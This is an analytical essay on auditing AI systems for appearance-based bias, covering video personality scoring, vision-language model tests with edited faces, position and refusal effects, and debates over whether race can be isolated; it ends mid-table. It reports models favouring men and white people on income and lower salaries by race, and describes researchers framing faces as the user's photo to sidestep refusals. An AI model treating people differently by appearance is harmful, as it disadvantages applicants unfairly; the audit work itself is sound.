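Software trained on people's ratings could pick up such a response if the raters judged people partly by their rooms. One widely used collection consists of YouTube clips of people talking to a camera, often at home, with personality ratings from paid online workers. *Background Hardly Matters* (2019) tests a different system and reaches the conclusion in its title, but it also identifies a flaw in that collection. The collection's makers had cut most of the videos into several 15-second clips, and 83 per cent of the test clips came from videos that had also supplied training clips. A network could therefore learn which score went with a particular living room and appear accurate on the test without learning anything that would apply to a new applicant. This makes earlier findings about backgrounds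 from the same collection hard to trust, whether or not they show an effect.

Inverse describes the darkened video of a Black woman as a hint of racial bias. But darkening a video also darkens the wall and the clothes, and makes every expression harder to see. A tester would need to darken videos of white people by the same amount to find out whether the software penalises all dim videos equally or penalises Black people more. Even an equal penalty would disadvantage applicants with poor cameras or lighting.

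### "Just like in a normal job interview"

Retorio replied that its software took these factors into account "just like in a normal job interview", according to Inverse. Human interviewers may well react to glasses or a tidy bookshelf. Recruiters could score the same pairs of videos to test the company's claim. If the glasses made no difference to their scores, the comparison with a normal interview would be wrong.

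If the recruiters did mark her down, this would show that the software had copied their impressions rather than measured her personality. Putting on glasses does not make anyone less conscientious, so if the actress's two scores differed by 10 points, at least one of them must have been wrong by 5 or more, whatever her true level. This argument works even without the missing baseline. If the glasses caused the fall, the score depends on something irrelevant, and if ordinary variation caused it, the score is unreliable.

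*An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022) tests Humantic AI and Crystal, two systems that infer personality from résumés or social media profiles, in a similar way. It tests the vendors' own assumptions and leaves open whether personality is measurable or predicts success at work. A company that sells a measure of a lasting trait assumes that the same person will get about the same score twice.

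Retorio's own material supports both readings of its scores. In its *Template interal Employees*, a letter for clients to send to their staff, Retorio promises a view of applicants "through the eyes of several 1000 recruiters", which describes a prediction of other people's impressions. But in its *Template external applicant*, it tells candidates that the process aims to understand the character behind their résumé, and that the software is like a colleague "not influenced by your gender, skin color or dialect". If thousands of recruiters share a prejudice, an accurate prediction of their impressions will include it. Retorio can defend the effect of glasses as a realistic copy of human judgement, but it can't also use the same scores as an unbiased measure of character.

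A better argument for automated scoring comes from Louis Hickman, who studies it. He says in Virginia Tech's *AI algorithms can add objectivity in assessing job applicants* that it can treat applicants equally, unaffected by an interviewer's tiredness or bad mood, or by irrelevant features such as glasses. Software doesn't get tired, but whether it ignores glasses depends on what it learned, and the actress's result suggests that Retorio's may not. Consistency can even make an error worse, because five employers using the same software would all deduct the same points for an applicant's glasses, when only one of five human interviewers might have disliked them.

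The sound test raises the opposite concern, because altering the audio had little effect on the scores. Inverse doesn't describe the alterations. If producers only added background noise, the result is not a fault, but a useful interview score should change if the answers do. Reporter Hilke Schellmann's test of another product, myInterview, gives clearer evidence. She applied for a fictitious job and answered the questions by reading out a German Wikipedia article on psychometrics. The software turned her German into meaningless English and rated her a 73 per cent match for the job, Quartz reports.

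### Comparing applicants of different races

If a bookshelf can raise a score, it confounds any comparison of two applicants filmed at home. Suppose a bookshelf adds 8 points for conscientiousness, and 60 per cent of white applicants but 30 per cent of Black applicants sit in front of one. White applicants will then score 2.4 points higher on average, even if the software does not respond to their faces.

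The setting can also hide a real effect. If the software deducts 5 points from a Black applicant because of his appearance and adds 8 for his bookshelf, he will score 3 points more than an otherwise identical white applicant in front of a plain wall. A tester who saw only those two scores might conclude that the software favoured the Black applicant. Filming everyone in one room with the same lamps, or giving every recording the same background, would remove this problem but still leave differences in voice, clothing and facial structure.

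*Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (Drage and Mackereth, 2022) quotes Retorio as saying that it compared the average scores of Black and white people, men and women, and old and young people in its datasets, and would adjust any significant differences. The company concluded from this that it evaluated applicants regardless of skin colour, gender or age.

Equal averages do not support that conclusion. In the bookshelf example, adding 2.4 points to every Black applicant's score would make the two averages equal. But a Black applicant without a bookshelf would still score 5.6 points lower than a white applicant with one, and a bookshelf would affect scores as much as before. The averages also come from Retorio's datasets, so they could be equal there but unequal among one employer's applicants, who may have different rooms, cameras and clothes.

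Drage and Mackereth object more broadly that such software helps to create the traits it is supposed to detect. They studied the companies' marketing and did not test the products, so the broadcaster's tests are more informative about what the software did.

A check of average scores by race, sex and age can also miss the effect of a feature that few people in each group share, such as a headscarf. If 2 per cent of the women in a dataset wore headscarves and each lost 10 points for it, the average for all women would fall by only 0.2 points.

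In the broadcaster's test, the actress scored higher on openness and conscientiousness and lower on neuroticism with a headscarf. This seemed to help her, but a lower neuroticism score might count against some applicants because, as Quartz notes, some employers regard higher neuroticism as a plus for certain positions. The result comes from one white actress. A scarf hides the hair and ears and changes the outline of the face, so a hood or a woollen hat might have affected her scores in the same way. To find out how the software treats Muslim women, a tester would need to film many women who normally wear a headscarf and compare their scores with and without it, if they were willing to take it off.

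Such an effect burdens some applicants more than others, even if the software responds only to the cloth. An applicant who learns that a bare wall lowers her score can move her chair, but a woman who wears a headscarf for religious reasons cannot reasonably be asked to remove it for a better score.

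## Vision-language models: edited faces in real photographs

Bayerischer Rundfunk's reporters could study only the five scores that Retorio's software produced. With a vision-language model, an outside tester can ask any question about a picture, such as who looks richer, who seems safer to approach or what salary an applicant should get. Testers also don't need video producers, because public image editors can follow a written instruction to change the face in a photograph and keep the rest of the scene the same. But the tester's choice of question can determine which group a model appears to favour.

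### Two sets of generated pictures

The first large tests of this kind used pictures generated from scratch. For *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) built a set called PAIRS with the image generator Midjourney. They requested a scene, such as a person cooking dinner, then asked for variations until they had a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man in nearly the same setting. The set has 200 pictures, four for each of 50 scenes.

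Four open models answered either-or questions about the images. When people wore hospital scrubs or other ambiguous work clothes, all four models chose the male-dominated job significantly more often for men than for women. Three of the four rated white people higher on social status, two of them significantly. In ten scenes that might show a crime, such as a person opening a window, no model's answers differed significantly between Black and white people.

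Ten scenes are too few to rule out a modest difference, and open-ended questions gave a less reassuring result. When describing a person in an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models linked the Black man with crime, three linked the white man with it, and none linked the white woman with it.

In *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) worked on a much larger scale. They used another generator, Stable Diffusion, to draw people in 260 occupations with different combinations of race, gender and physical characteristics. To keep the rest of each scene consistent, they reused the generator's internal maps of which words affected which parts of the picture. They generated 5.4 million pictures and kept 170,832, about 3 per cent, after filtering.

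One filter kept a set of pictures only if CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, could detect the intended attributes in enough of them. The filter therefore favoured pictures in which CLIP could easily tell the groups apart. Because CLIP was also one of the six models tested, this may have made its preferences look stronger than they would be on ordinary photographs.

To measure bias, Howard and colleagues gave each model a neutral caption such as "a construction worker" and took the 12 best-matching pictures from a pool covering 12 combinations of race and gender. They then divided the most over-represented group's share of those pictures by its fair share and took the natural logarithm. If that group is Indian men, with three of the 12 pictures instead of one, the score is ln 3, or 1.10. On occupations held back for testing, CLIP averaged 1.02 and ALIP averaged 1.40. But picking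 12 pictures at random would also give an average score of about 1.0, because some group usually gets two or three of them by chance. CLIP's average is therefore weak evidence of bias, while ALIP's is well above what chance would produce.

In both sets, the generator may introduce other differences that correlate with race. If Midjourney drew Black cooks in slightly dimmer kitchens, for example, a model might respond to the kitchen. Fraser and Kiritchenko accept that small differences could affect their results, but argue that a model whose bias grows with such differences has a problem anyway. Their criticism of the model is fair, but it doesn't help a tester determine whether the face or the kitchen caused the answer.

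### Forty-eight photographs, ten faces each

For *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (January 2026), Chen and colleagues chose eight real photographs for each of six occupations: chief executive, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer. They used a Google image editor to make ten versions of each photograph, with a new face for each combination of two genders and five races (white, Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern). All 480 pictures are edited, so the test never compares an edited face with an untouched one.

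Every edit used the same written instruction, with only the name of the target group changed. The editor was to keep the background, camera angle, posture, clothing, expression, approximate age and lighting, and to change only the face, without exaggerating racial traits. Hairstyle and accessories were also allowed to change where the new face required it. This exception could matter, because hair length affected the gender classifiers that Balakrishnan and colleagues tested.

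As a check, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, name the race and gender of the person in a sample of the pictures. Its answers matched the intended combination 97.9 per cent of the time. The edits were therefore recognisable, but this check can't rule out other changes to the pictures, and caricatured faces might score even higher.

They also measured the average pixel change, which was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it. They take this as evidence that the edits stayed mainly on the face. But a face usually fills only a small part of a photograph. If it fills 5 per cent of the frame, about three quarters of the total change lies outside it. Much of that change may be invisible to people, but Twitter's bias bounty showed that almost invisible pixels could affect its cropper.

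The editing also changed some expressions. A model sorted the faces into smiling, neutral and serious, and 12.1 per cent differed from the usual expression for their photograph. When Chen and colleagues left those faces out and repeated one of their tests, the groups ranked in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.94), so a change from neutral to smiling doesn't explain that result. But three categories are too coarse to catch a slightly warmer smile, and the 12.1 per cent covers all groups together, so we can't tell from it whether the editor made women smile more often than men.

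The check with a second editor is less convincing. Chen and colleagues edited 12 of the photographs with OpenAI's image editor and asked three models to estimate each person's salary and education. They conclude that the main patterns do not depend on one editor. But they compared the editors on gender and race gaps for each model and question, and in five of these 12 comparisons the two editors gave gaps in the same direction only half the time, as expected by chance. The disagreement may be noise, since each occupation contributed only two photographs, but a check that small cannot provide much reassurance.

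### What image editors change without being asked

Other studies suggest that unrequested changes affect some groups more than others. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, tested three openly available image editors on 84 portraits with 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a doctor, a cleaner or a wheelchair user. No instruction mentioned skin or race, yet the editors lightened the skin in 62 to 71 per cent of the 5,040 results. The rate was 72 to 75 per cent for Indian and Black people and 44 per cent for white people.

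Two vision-language models made those judgements. Human raters who scored 500 of the same pictures saw only about a third as much lightening on average, though they also found significant differences between races. The size of the effect is uncertain, but if a tester used such an editor to put every applicant in a suit, the editor might also lighten Black applicants' skin more often than white applicants' skin.

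Seo and colleagues reduced unwanted racial changes by adding a description of the person's skin, eyes, nose, lips and hair to the instructions for the editor that altered race most. On a five-point scale of such change, the score fell by 1.48 points for Black portraits and 0.06 for white ones.

Checking only the requested change would miss any other changes an editor makes to a face. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found that most editors carried out most types of request about equally well across gender and skin tone. But on one of its two collections of faces, every editor made significantly different amounts of unrequested changes to men and women.

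### Three ways of asking

Chen and colleagues tested five models on their pictures in three tasks. In the first, they showed a model two versions of the same photograph and asked it to choose the person who appeared to earn more, who appeared better educated, or whom it would feel more comfortable approaching for directions.

The model's instructions were to approximate how people in society might judge others, even if those judgements reflected stereotypes. A model that chose the white man as the higher earner may have been following these instructions. This task is therefore better evidence of which stereotypes a model has learned than of how it would treat an applicant.

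The table shows how one-sided the choices were for four of the models. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons won by the more successful group in a pair, such as Black women and white men, averaged over all 45 pairs. A model choosing at random would average about 56%, because one group usually gets slightly ahead by chance.

| Model | Earns more | Better educated | Safer to approach |
|---|---|---|---|
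| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 92 | 68 |
| GPT-5 | 92 | 89 | 72 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 89 | 68 | 76 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 88 | 75 | 79 |

The models favoured men on questions about income and women on questions about safety. On education, GPT-5 and Gemini tended to favour men, while Llama and Qwen had weaker, more mixed preferences. An audit that averaged results across questions could miss the opposite preferences on income and safety. Race and gender also interacted. On income, Black women often lost to nearly every other group, while white men usually did well.

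In the second task, the models saw one picture at a time and estimated the person's salary band or education level. They generally put men in higher salary bands than women, and white people above most other groups. GPT-5 gave women slightly higher education levels than men, although it had tended to choose men when it compared two pictures.

That reversal may be partly noise. Chen and colleagues resampled the 48 photographs to see how much the results depended on which ones were used. The 95 per cent interval for the gender gap excluded zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question, and the interval for the race gap excluded zero in four. The intervals for another measure, how much the whole spread of answers differed between groups, excluded zero in all eight. But that measure can't be negative, and random variation pushes it above zero even when a model treats the groups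 alike, so this result is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems.

Flipping the pictures left to right gives a useful baseline because it should not affect anyone's apparent salary. The flip changed the chosen salary band in about 18 per cent of cases, so many single answers were evidently close calls, but the differences between groups did not change significantly. DeepSeek-VL2, by contrast, often chose the same option for everyone, and a model that does so will pass any edit test.

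Chen and colleagues examined the effect of controlling clothing and background by comparing Gemini's answers on the edited pictures with its answers on VisBias, an earlier set of unedited photographs. On salary, the measure of spread was larger on VisBias than on the edited pictures, about five times as large for Black people and twelve times as large for Middle Eastern people. On education, it was smaller on VisBias for three of the five racial groups. Clothing and setting may account for much of the salary difference in ordinary photographs, but the comparison is loose because the two sets also show different people.

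### The same face and a salary in dollars

The third task is closest to a real decision. The model received an occupation, a short biography and one of the portraits, and had to recommend an annual salary in dollars. Chen and colleagues paired each of the 50 biographies per occupation with all 80 portraits, for a total of 24,000 requests.

| Model | Race, all occupations (p) | Gender, all occupations (p) | Occupations with a race effect (p < 0.05) |
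|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | < 0.001 | 0.133 | 6 of 6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.055 | 0.349 | 1 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.470 | 0.082 | 3 of 6 |

Chen and colleagues stress that changing only the face could alter the recommended salary, especially for chief executives, and that effects in opposite directions can cancel when occupations are pooled. But GPT-5 showed a significant race effect only for doctors, and one p-value below 0.05 among six results would not be surprising by chance. For chief executives, a few very high salaries can produce a large gap in the average that is not statistically reliable.

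Even these p-values may be too small. The analysis treats each photograph as a new case whenever it is paired with a different biography, so every portrait counts 50 times. Correcting for this would weaken the evidence against Llama and probably wouldn't make GPT-5's result significant.

GPT-5 was therefore very decisive about who looked richer, but showed little reliable sign of assigning people different salaries. These results are compatible because a forced choice, like a crop, shows which face the model favored but not by how much. The biography also gave the model relevant information to use instead of the face. The salary task is a better guide to how such a model would treat job applications, while the forced choices are better for finding out which associations it has learned.

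### Which picture comes first

The order of two pictures can affect a vision-language model's choice, just as it could have affected Twitter's cropper. Chen and colleagues therefore showed every pair twice, swapping the labels A and B, and kept the comparison only if the model chose the same face both times. They dropped 19.2 per cent of 6,480 comparisons. Refusals accounted for 87.3 per cent of those dropped, and changes in the chosen face for the rest.

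The first option was chosen 51.1 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 43.9 to 58.3), a preference Chen and colleagues call negligible. An interval that wide implies about 180 answers, so the figure appears to come from a small part of the test.

Position can influence a model's choices even when it picks the first option about 50 per cent of the time. If the model picks the same face in both orders, it picks that face once from first place and once from second, so the pair contributes exactly 50 per cent. Only pairs in which it picks the same place twice can move the overall rate. If it picks first place twice in 6 pairs out of 100 and second place twice in 4, the overall rate for the first option is 51 per cent. Chen and colleagues' result therefore suggests that differences between the faces usually outweighed position, and on income those differences were large.

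Position matters more when the choice is harder. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model picked the best picture for each of 300 prompts. It chose the first picture 44.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 27.8 per cent expected from an even spread. Changing the order of the pictures changed its choice on 54 per cent of prompts. Replacing the letter labels with arbitrary codes raised the first picture's share to 51.8 per cent, so a preference for the letter A did not cause the bias.

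The effect also varies between models. In *EditReward* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash judged pairs of images correctly 55.3 per cent of the time when the better one was on the left and 50.2 per cent when it was on the right. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) reordered the written answers to questions about pictures. LLaVA models always did best when the correct answer came first, while Qwen models were the least affected. But a Qwen model was strongly affected when it chose among pictures, so a model that is steady in one task may not be steady in another.

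Discarding inconsistent pairs removes the closest comparisons, which makes preferences look stronger. Suppose a model sees 100 pairs of a man and a woman, each in both orders. It picks the man both times in 60 pairs, the woman both times in 20, and whoever comes first in the other 20. The man wins 75 per cent of the pairs if the tester discards the inconsistent ones, but 70 per cent if the tester counts each of them as half a win for the man and half for the woman. In Chen and colleagues' test, only about 2.4 per cent of pairs were inconsistent, so counting them this way would reduce a 90 per cent win rate to about 89 per cent.

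### When the model refuses

Refusals are a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues lost 9 per cent of comparisons on education and 13 per cent on income, but 35 per cent on safety, where refusals were most frequent. Suppose a model answers 65 out of 100 safety comparisons, and women win 70 per cent of those, or 45.5. If the model had answered the other 35 as well, women's share could have been anywhere from 45.5 to 80.5 per cent.

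Dropping refusals can hide bias or exaggerate it, depending on when the model refuses. The remaining comparisons understate the bias if the model declines mainly when a stereotype would have settled the answer, and overstate it if the model declines mainly when the two people seem equally approachable. Chen and colleagues kept the same proportion of comparisons for men and women, but on the safety question the proportion varied by about 11 percentage points between races, and refusing to judge one group more often is itself a difference in treatment.

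Fraser and Kiritchenko instead included refusals in the average, scoring a high-status answer as 1, a low-status answer as −1 and a refusal as 0. A model that refused 40 per cent of the time and chose the high-status answer the rest of the time would score 0.6. This method measures how unequal the answers are across all requests, while dropping refusals measures this only across the requests the model answers. Either method is reasonable if the tester also reports the refusal rate for each group.

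PAIRS has become harder to use because some models refuse many of its prompts. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) sampled 300 of them in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* and found that GPT-5 refused 52 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81 per cent. On another test, both models refused more than 95 per cent.

To avoid refusals, the researchers attached a face as the user's own photograph but gave the model a task that wasn't about the photograph, which was to write a story about an imaginary person, explain a technical term or answer exam questions. None of the models they checked for refusals declined, and all 20 that they tested for bias gave answers that varied with the user's apparent race or gender. For example, stories more often featured mechanics when the user appeared to be a man and nurses when the user appeared to be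 a woman.

On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 scored 14.5 for gender and 16.8 for race in the stories, but 0.5 and 0.4 on the exam questions. Hirota and colleagues used photographs of different people, matched on age and on race or gender, and did not edit faces. Differences in background and expression could therefore explain some of the variation. Random differences between stories would also raise the scores, because the scores can't fall below zero. The low exam scores are easier to interpret because they make a large effect of any kind unlikely.

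### Newer tests and smaller effects

OpenAI and Google have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with newer models, so these results describe an earlier generation. Later work has also asked questions that are not about the person. In *GeoBiaset*, Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026) inserted people of seven racial categories into 329 real scenes and asked seven systems where each photograph was taken. When the person's race did not match the region, continent-level accuracy fell by 16 to 47 per cent compared with the original scene.

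Unlike "who looks richer?", the question of where a photograph was taken has a correct answer. Changing the person in a photograph of a Norwegian street doesn't change where it was taken, so a system makes an error if it shifts its guess towards Asia when the person is East Asian. For some racial categories, inserting a person who matched the region made the guesses more accurate, which is what we would expect if the systems used race as a clue to location.

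The editing was much less precise than in Chen and colleagues' test. The background around the inserted person changed by about 25 levels (root mean square) on a scale from 0 to 255, and the person covered part of the scene. Niccoli and colleagues concluded from masking experiments that neither problem fully explained the loss of accuracy. Comparing two inserted people in the same scene is safer than comparing either with the empty scene, because both pictures have then been edited.

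Some tests of language models that use names instead of faces have found no reliable effect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who fixed their analysis in advance and varied only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical care. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as the demographic differences did. The tests with faces showed a similar contrast between forced choices and salaries, although names and faces may carry different associations.

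A bias may even reverse in newer models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) sent paired résumés to 14 language models, with more than 24,000 pairs of applications for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92. The racial preference reversed in later generations, and the models from 2024 onwards either favoured women or showed no gender gap. To find out whether GPT-5's preference for men on income persists in its successors, a tester therefore has to run the pairs again with the same pictures, wording and rule for refusals.

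## Whether changing skin tone changes race

Chen and colleagues told an image editor to replace the face in a photograph with one of another race and keep everything else the same. This isolates race only if race can change on its own, as a tie can. Recolouring skin also requires that skin tone alone can stand for race. Many philosophers and social scientists think race cannot be isolated in this way. If they are right, such an edit can still change a model's output, but it may be wrong to call that change an effect of race.

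Courts and computer scientists make the same assumption. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, quote a 2020 US Supreme Court ruling on sex discrimination at work, which describes a test that tells judges to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". A formal version, counterfactual fairness, is the subject of criticism by Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*. A prediction Ŷ is fair to a person of race *a* with other recorded features *x* if, for every outcome *y* and every other race *a*′,

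P(Ŷ with race set to *a* = *y* | *x*, *a*) = P(Ŷ with race set to *a*′ = *y* | *x*, *a*)

The equation doesn't specify what setting a person's race to *a*′ involves, so the modeller has to decide. Kasirzadeh and Smart give the example of Nora, a Latina woman whose bank refuses her a loan. Would she have got the loan if she had not been Latina? The answer may depend on whether the imagined Nora keeps her surname, her neighbourhood and her school.

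### The case against isolating race

The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann makes the strongest objection in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019). The paper starts with a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy, made up as a white man, gets a free newspaper and a $50,000 loan without collateral. The sketch is in effect a paired test. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that such tests can provide evidence of discrimination, but denies that they do so by isolating race.

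Her argument rests on social constructionism, the view that racial categories came from history, including slavery, colonisation and segregation, rather than biology. On this view, skin colour is a sign of a person's racial category, and the category consists of the social relations and meanings that make skin colour matter. To isolate the effect of race, a tester would need two people who were identical in every other way, but race changes what their other characteristics mean. If two résumés list a high-school diploma, an employer may assume that the Black applicant went to a worse school, because segregation left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools. The tester could name the same, mostly white school on both résumés, but then the Black applicant would have a more unusual history than the white one.

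Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, frame the problem in terms of modularity, the assumption in causal models that one part of a system can change while the others work as before. They use Catholicism to show where this assumption fails. An individual Catholic can stop going to Mass and still be Catholic, but if no Catholics went to Mass or recognised the pope, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now. Those practices are part of what Catholicism is, just as hydrogen and oxygen make up water rather than cause it. They argue that many supposed effects of sex and race are likewise part of what those categories are.

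If so, choosing what to hold fixed means taking a position on what discrimination is. Kohler-Hausmann imagines a man and a woman who apply for jobs with identical résumés, wearing identical skirts. A tester who calls it sex discrimination when employers reject the man more often is assuming that employers should treat a man in a skirt as they would treat a woman in one. A tester who dresses each applicant conventionally is testing for a different kind of equal treatment, and statistics can't settle which test is right.

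The size of an effect does not show why it matters. Suppose a model lowers a portrait's score by three points when a tester adds freckles, and by three points when the tester darkens the skin. The two effects are the same size, but only the second adds to a long history of treating people worse because of their race. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that calling something discrimination requires both an account of what race is in a particular society and a moral judgement about how people should be treated.

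This is a good argument against reporting the effect of an edit as the effect of race alone, but it is much weaker against the narrower claim that darkening the skin in a picture changed a model's output.

### A portrait with darker skin

Suppose a model scores applicants' photographs from 0 to 100 for how professional they look, and it gives a white man's portrait 70. A tester darkens the skin in the portrait without changing the man's features, hair, clothes or background, and the score falls to 67.

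The three points measure how the model responds to darker skin on this face, including the change in contrast that comes with it. They don't measure how it responds to facial features or hair that differ on average between groups, or to the places where people take their photographs. The edit may not even change the race people see, since the man might just look tanned and white.

Skin tone also varies within racial groups, and can matter there too. In *The Gendered Impacts of Perceived Skin Tone*, Abramitzky, Conway and colleagues studied African Americans in US censuses from 1870 to 1940, when census-takers classified some as "Black" and others as "Mulatto". The researchers found large gaps in education and income between people with darker and lighter perceived skin. A model could similarly treat a light-skinned and a dark-skinned Black man differently, and comparing white and Black averages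 would not show it.

Editing the whole face changes more of the features people use to judge race than changing skin tone alone does. The table gives invented scores for four versions of the portrait.

| Skin | Original features and hair | Features and hair edited to look like a Black man's |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 70 | 66 |
| Dark | 67 | 58 |

Editing the whole face lowers the score by 12 points. Darkening the skin alone lowers it by 3, and editing only the features and hair lowers it by 4. The other 5 points appear only when the skin, features and hair all change. Testing only recoloured skin would have found a quarter of the drop. This is a practical concern because recolouring accounted for only a small part of the gap in errors in the gender-classifier studies.

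The 12-point result is closer to how the model would treat a Black man in the same photograph, though it has the same limits as the whole-face edits in Liang and colleagues' face recognition tests. It also leaves out the effect of setting, because both men have the same clothes and background.

### Race as a bundle of elements

Political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow accept that race is socially constructed, but argue in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (2016) that it consists of many elements, including skin colour, names, dialect and neighbourhood, and that researchers can vary some of them. They recommend studies that expose people to a racial cue, such as a name, and studies that compare members of the same group who differ in one element. The census study is of the second kind, because Abramitzky and colleagues found 36,329 families in which census-takers had classified same-sex siblings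 differently.

On this view, the darkened portrait is a legitimate test of one element, and the tester should report the result as a three-point response to skin tone. This advice is sensible, and most of the recolouring studies could follow it by changing a few words.

Kohler-Hausmann replies that the metaphor implies each stick would keep the same effect when the others changed. She argues that race has the effects it does because of how its parts fit together. The table shows what this could look like in a model. Darker skin lowers the man's score by 3 points with his original features and by 8 with the edited ones, so no single number describes the effect of skin tone.

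A tester can partly address this problem by varying the elements together, as in the table, and reporting the interaction. But the number of versions doubles with each new element, so ten elements would require 1,024 versions of every portrait. The tester also needs a reason for including some elements and not others. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023), the philosopher Naftali Weinberger complains that the bundle account does little to specify what belongs in the bundle. A blog post, *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality* (2014), endorses the approach but questions whether such studies vary race at all, or only the conditions in which people encounter it.

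### Perceived race

Another reply focuses on whoever is judging the picture rather than the person in it. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, point out that researchers can't assign someone a different race but can change the race a decision-maker perceives. In a test of employers, the subject of the experiment is then the employer, not the applicant.

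This also means the treatment occurs when the decision-maker first perceives the person's race. A researcher may hold constant anything settled before then, such as an applicant's schooling, but should not adjust for anything the perception may have influenced. In a case Kohler-Hausmann describes, a federal judge ruled in 2015 against the US Justice Department, which had accused a North Carolina sheriff's office of discriminating against Latinos. The department's expert had analysed 20,059 records of traffic stops, and the judge objected that he had not controlled for factors such as how drivers responded to the police. But officers observe a driver's response only after seeing the driver, and their perception of race may affect both the response and how they record it.

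A tester can easily make the same mistake with a vision-language model. Suppose the model describes each portrait and then recommends a salary. If darkening a man's skin leads the model to describe him as less friendly and recommend a lower salary, a tester who compares only portraits with equally friendly descriptions will remove part of the effect of the darker skin.

Based on Greiner and Rubin's approach, a tester could check the darkened portrait by asking people what race the man appears to be. If 90 out of 100 still say white, the edit changed his skin tone but hardly changed his perceived race. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they had GPT-4o label the race of the people in their edited pictures. The check works less well for a system like Twitter's cropper, which can't label race.

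It is also unclear what a perception of race includes. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) imagine a society that believes in witches, where an anthropologist shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a stick. The stick moves the same way each time, but the action people see depends on her hat. If it is pointed, they see a witch casting a spell, and if it is flat, they see a woman talking to herself and waving a branch.

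Experiments on racial perception give similar results. In one that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite, people were more likely to see a push as violent if they thought the person pushing was Black. In another, people more often classified faces as white when the person wore high-status clothes. Testers therefore have to decide whether such associations are part of perceiving race and should vary with it, or are confounders to hold constant.

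In many tests of vision-language models, I think the tester wants to find the associations. If a model labels the same push violent only when a Black man does it, that is a useful result, and removing the difference in descriptions would hide it.

Kasirzadeh and Smart reject the move to perceived race because people disagree about what race is, so there is no agreed perception to change. They suspect that counterfactual fairness works only on a discredited biological view of race. Sceptics say that races do not exist, and Kasirzadeh and Smart think constructionists can't separate race from the social purposes for which they keep the concept. This argument is hasty, because a constructionist can still specify which cues a test will change. But Kasirzadeh and Smart also give useful practical advice, which is that developers should write down what they take race to be, whom they consulted, and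 why they consider two versions of a person similar enough to compare.

### Changing the signal

Weinberger argues that résumé studies test for racial discrimination by manipulating a signal of race, without changing race itself or treating it as nothing more than the signal. He compares this with the art market. A researcher can't turn a forgery into an original to see how authenticity affects its price, but can list an authentic painting as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The label affects their offers because they take it as evidence of whether the painting is authentic.

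A signal of race has to be one that people recognise. For their résumé study, Bertrand and Mullainathan surveyed how people perceived different names. They left out Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African-American names but which respondents did not perceive that way. Darkening the skin in a portrait may fail the same test if the rest of the face still suggests that the person is white.

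A résumé can have just one strong signal of race, but a photograph usually has several. Changing only one may make the signals conflict, while changing them all may leave little of the original person. Weinberger accepts that causal tests stop making sense when the list of signals becomes open-ended, because changing someone's race is then no different from changing everything about them. An edit of skin, features and hair falls between these extremes, which is a good reason to use it alongside the skin-only edit.

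Weinberger also has a good answer to Kohler-Hausmann's example of an imaginary society in which commoners step off the pavement for Royals, who wear purple capes. Kohler-Hausmann argues that experimenting with capes would miss what makes someone a Royal. Weinberger agrees that putting a cape on a commoner wouldn't explain why Royals have their status, but it would show whether pedestrians treat people differently when they take them for Royals. Most paired image tests have a similarly limited aim.

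Mossé and colleagues offer a precise way to state the remaining disagreement. They treat race as a higher-level description of many lower-level features, just as "red" is a higher-level description of crimson and scarlet. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, changing an object from crimson to cyan has the same effect as changing it from scarlet to turquoise, so "red" is a good summary of what the bird responds to.

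A tester using portraits must first list which changes to a face count as changing race, then check whether they have similar effects. If three different whole-face edits lower the man's score by 11, 12 and 13 points, the tester can fairly say that he loses about 12 points for appearing Black. If they lower it by 0, 6 and 30 points, the average is also 12, but it describes the model's behaviour poorly. Anyone who thinks the list leaves out something important, such as hair, can add it and run the test again.

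### Whether to equalise smiles

A tester also has to decide what to do about features that differ between groups in real photographs. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's 2020 paper discusses a similar problem in graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants, but the rates were about equal when department was held constant. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments. Whether that clears the university depends partly on whether the choice of department is a fair reason for the difference.

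Smiles raise the same problem in photographs. The invented system in the earlier two-by-two example rewards smiles less on dark skin. Suppose again that 80 per cent of the light-skinned people smile and 30 per cent of the dark-skinned people do.

| What the tester does about smiles | Light-skinned people selected (per cent) | Dark-skinned people selected (per cent) | Gap (points) |
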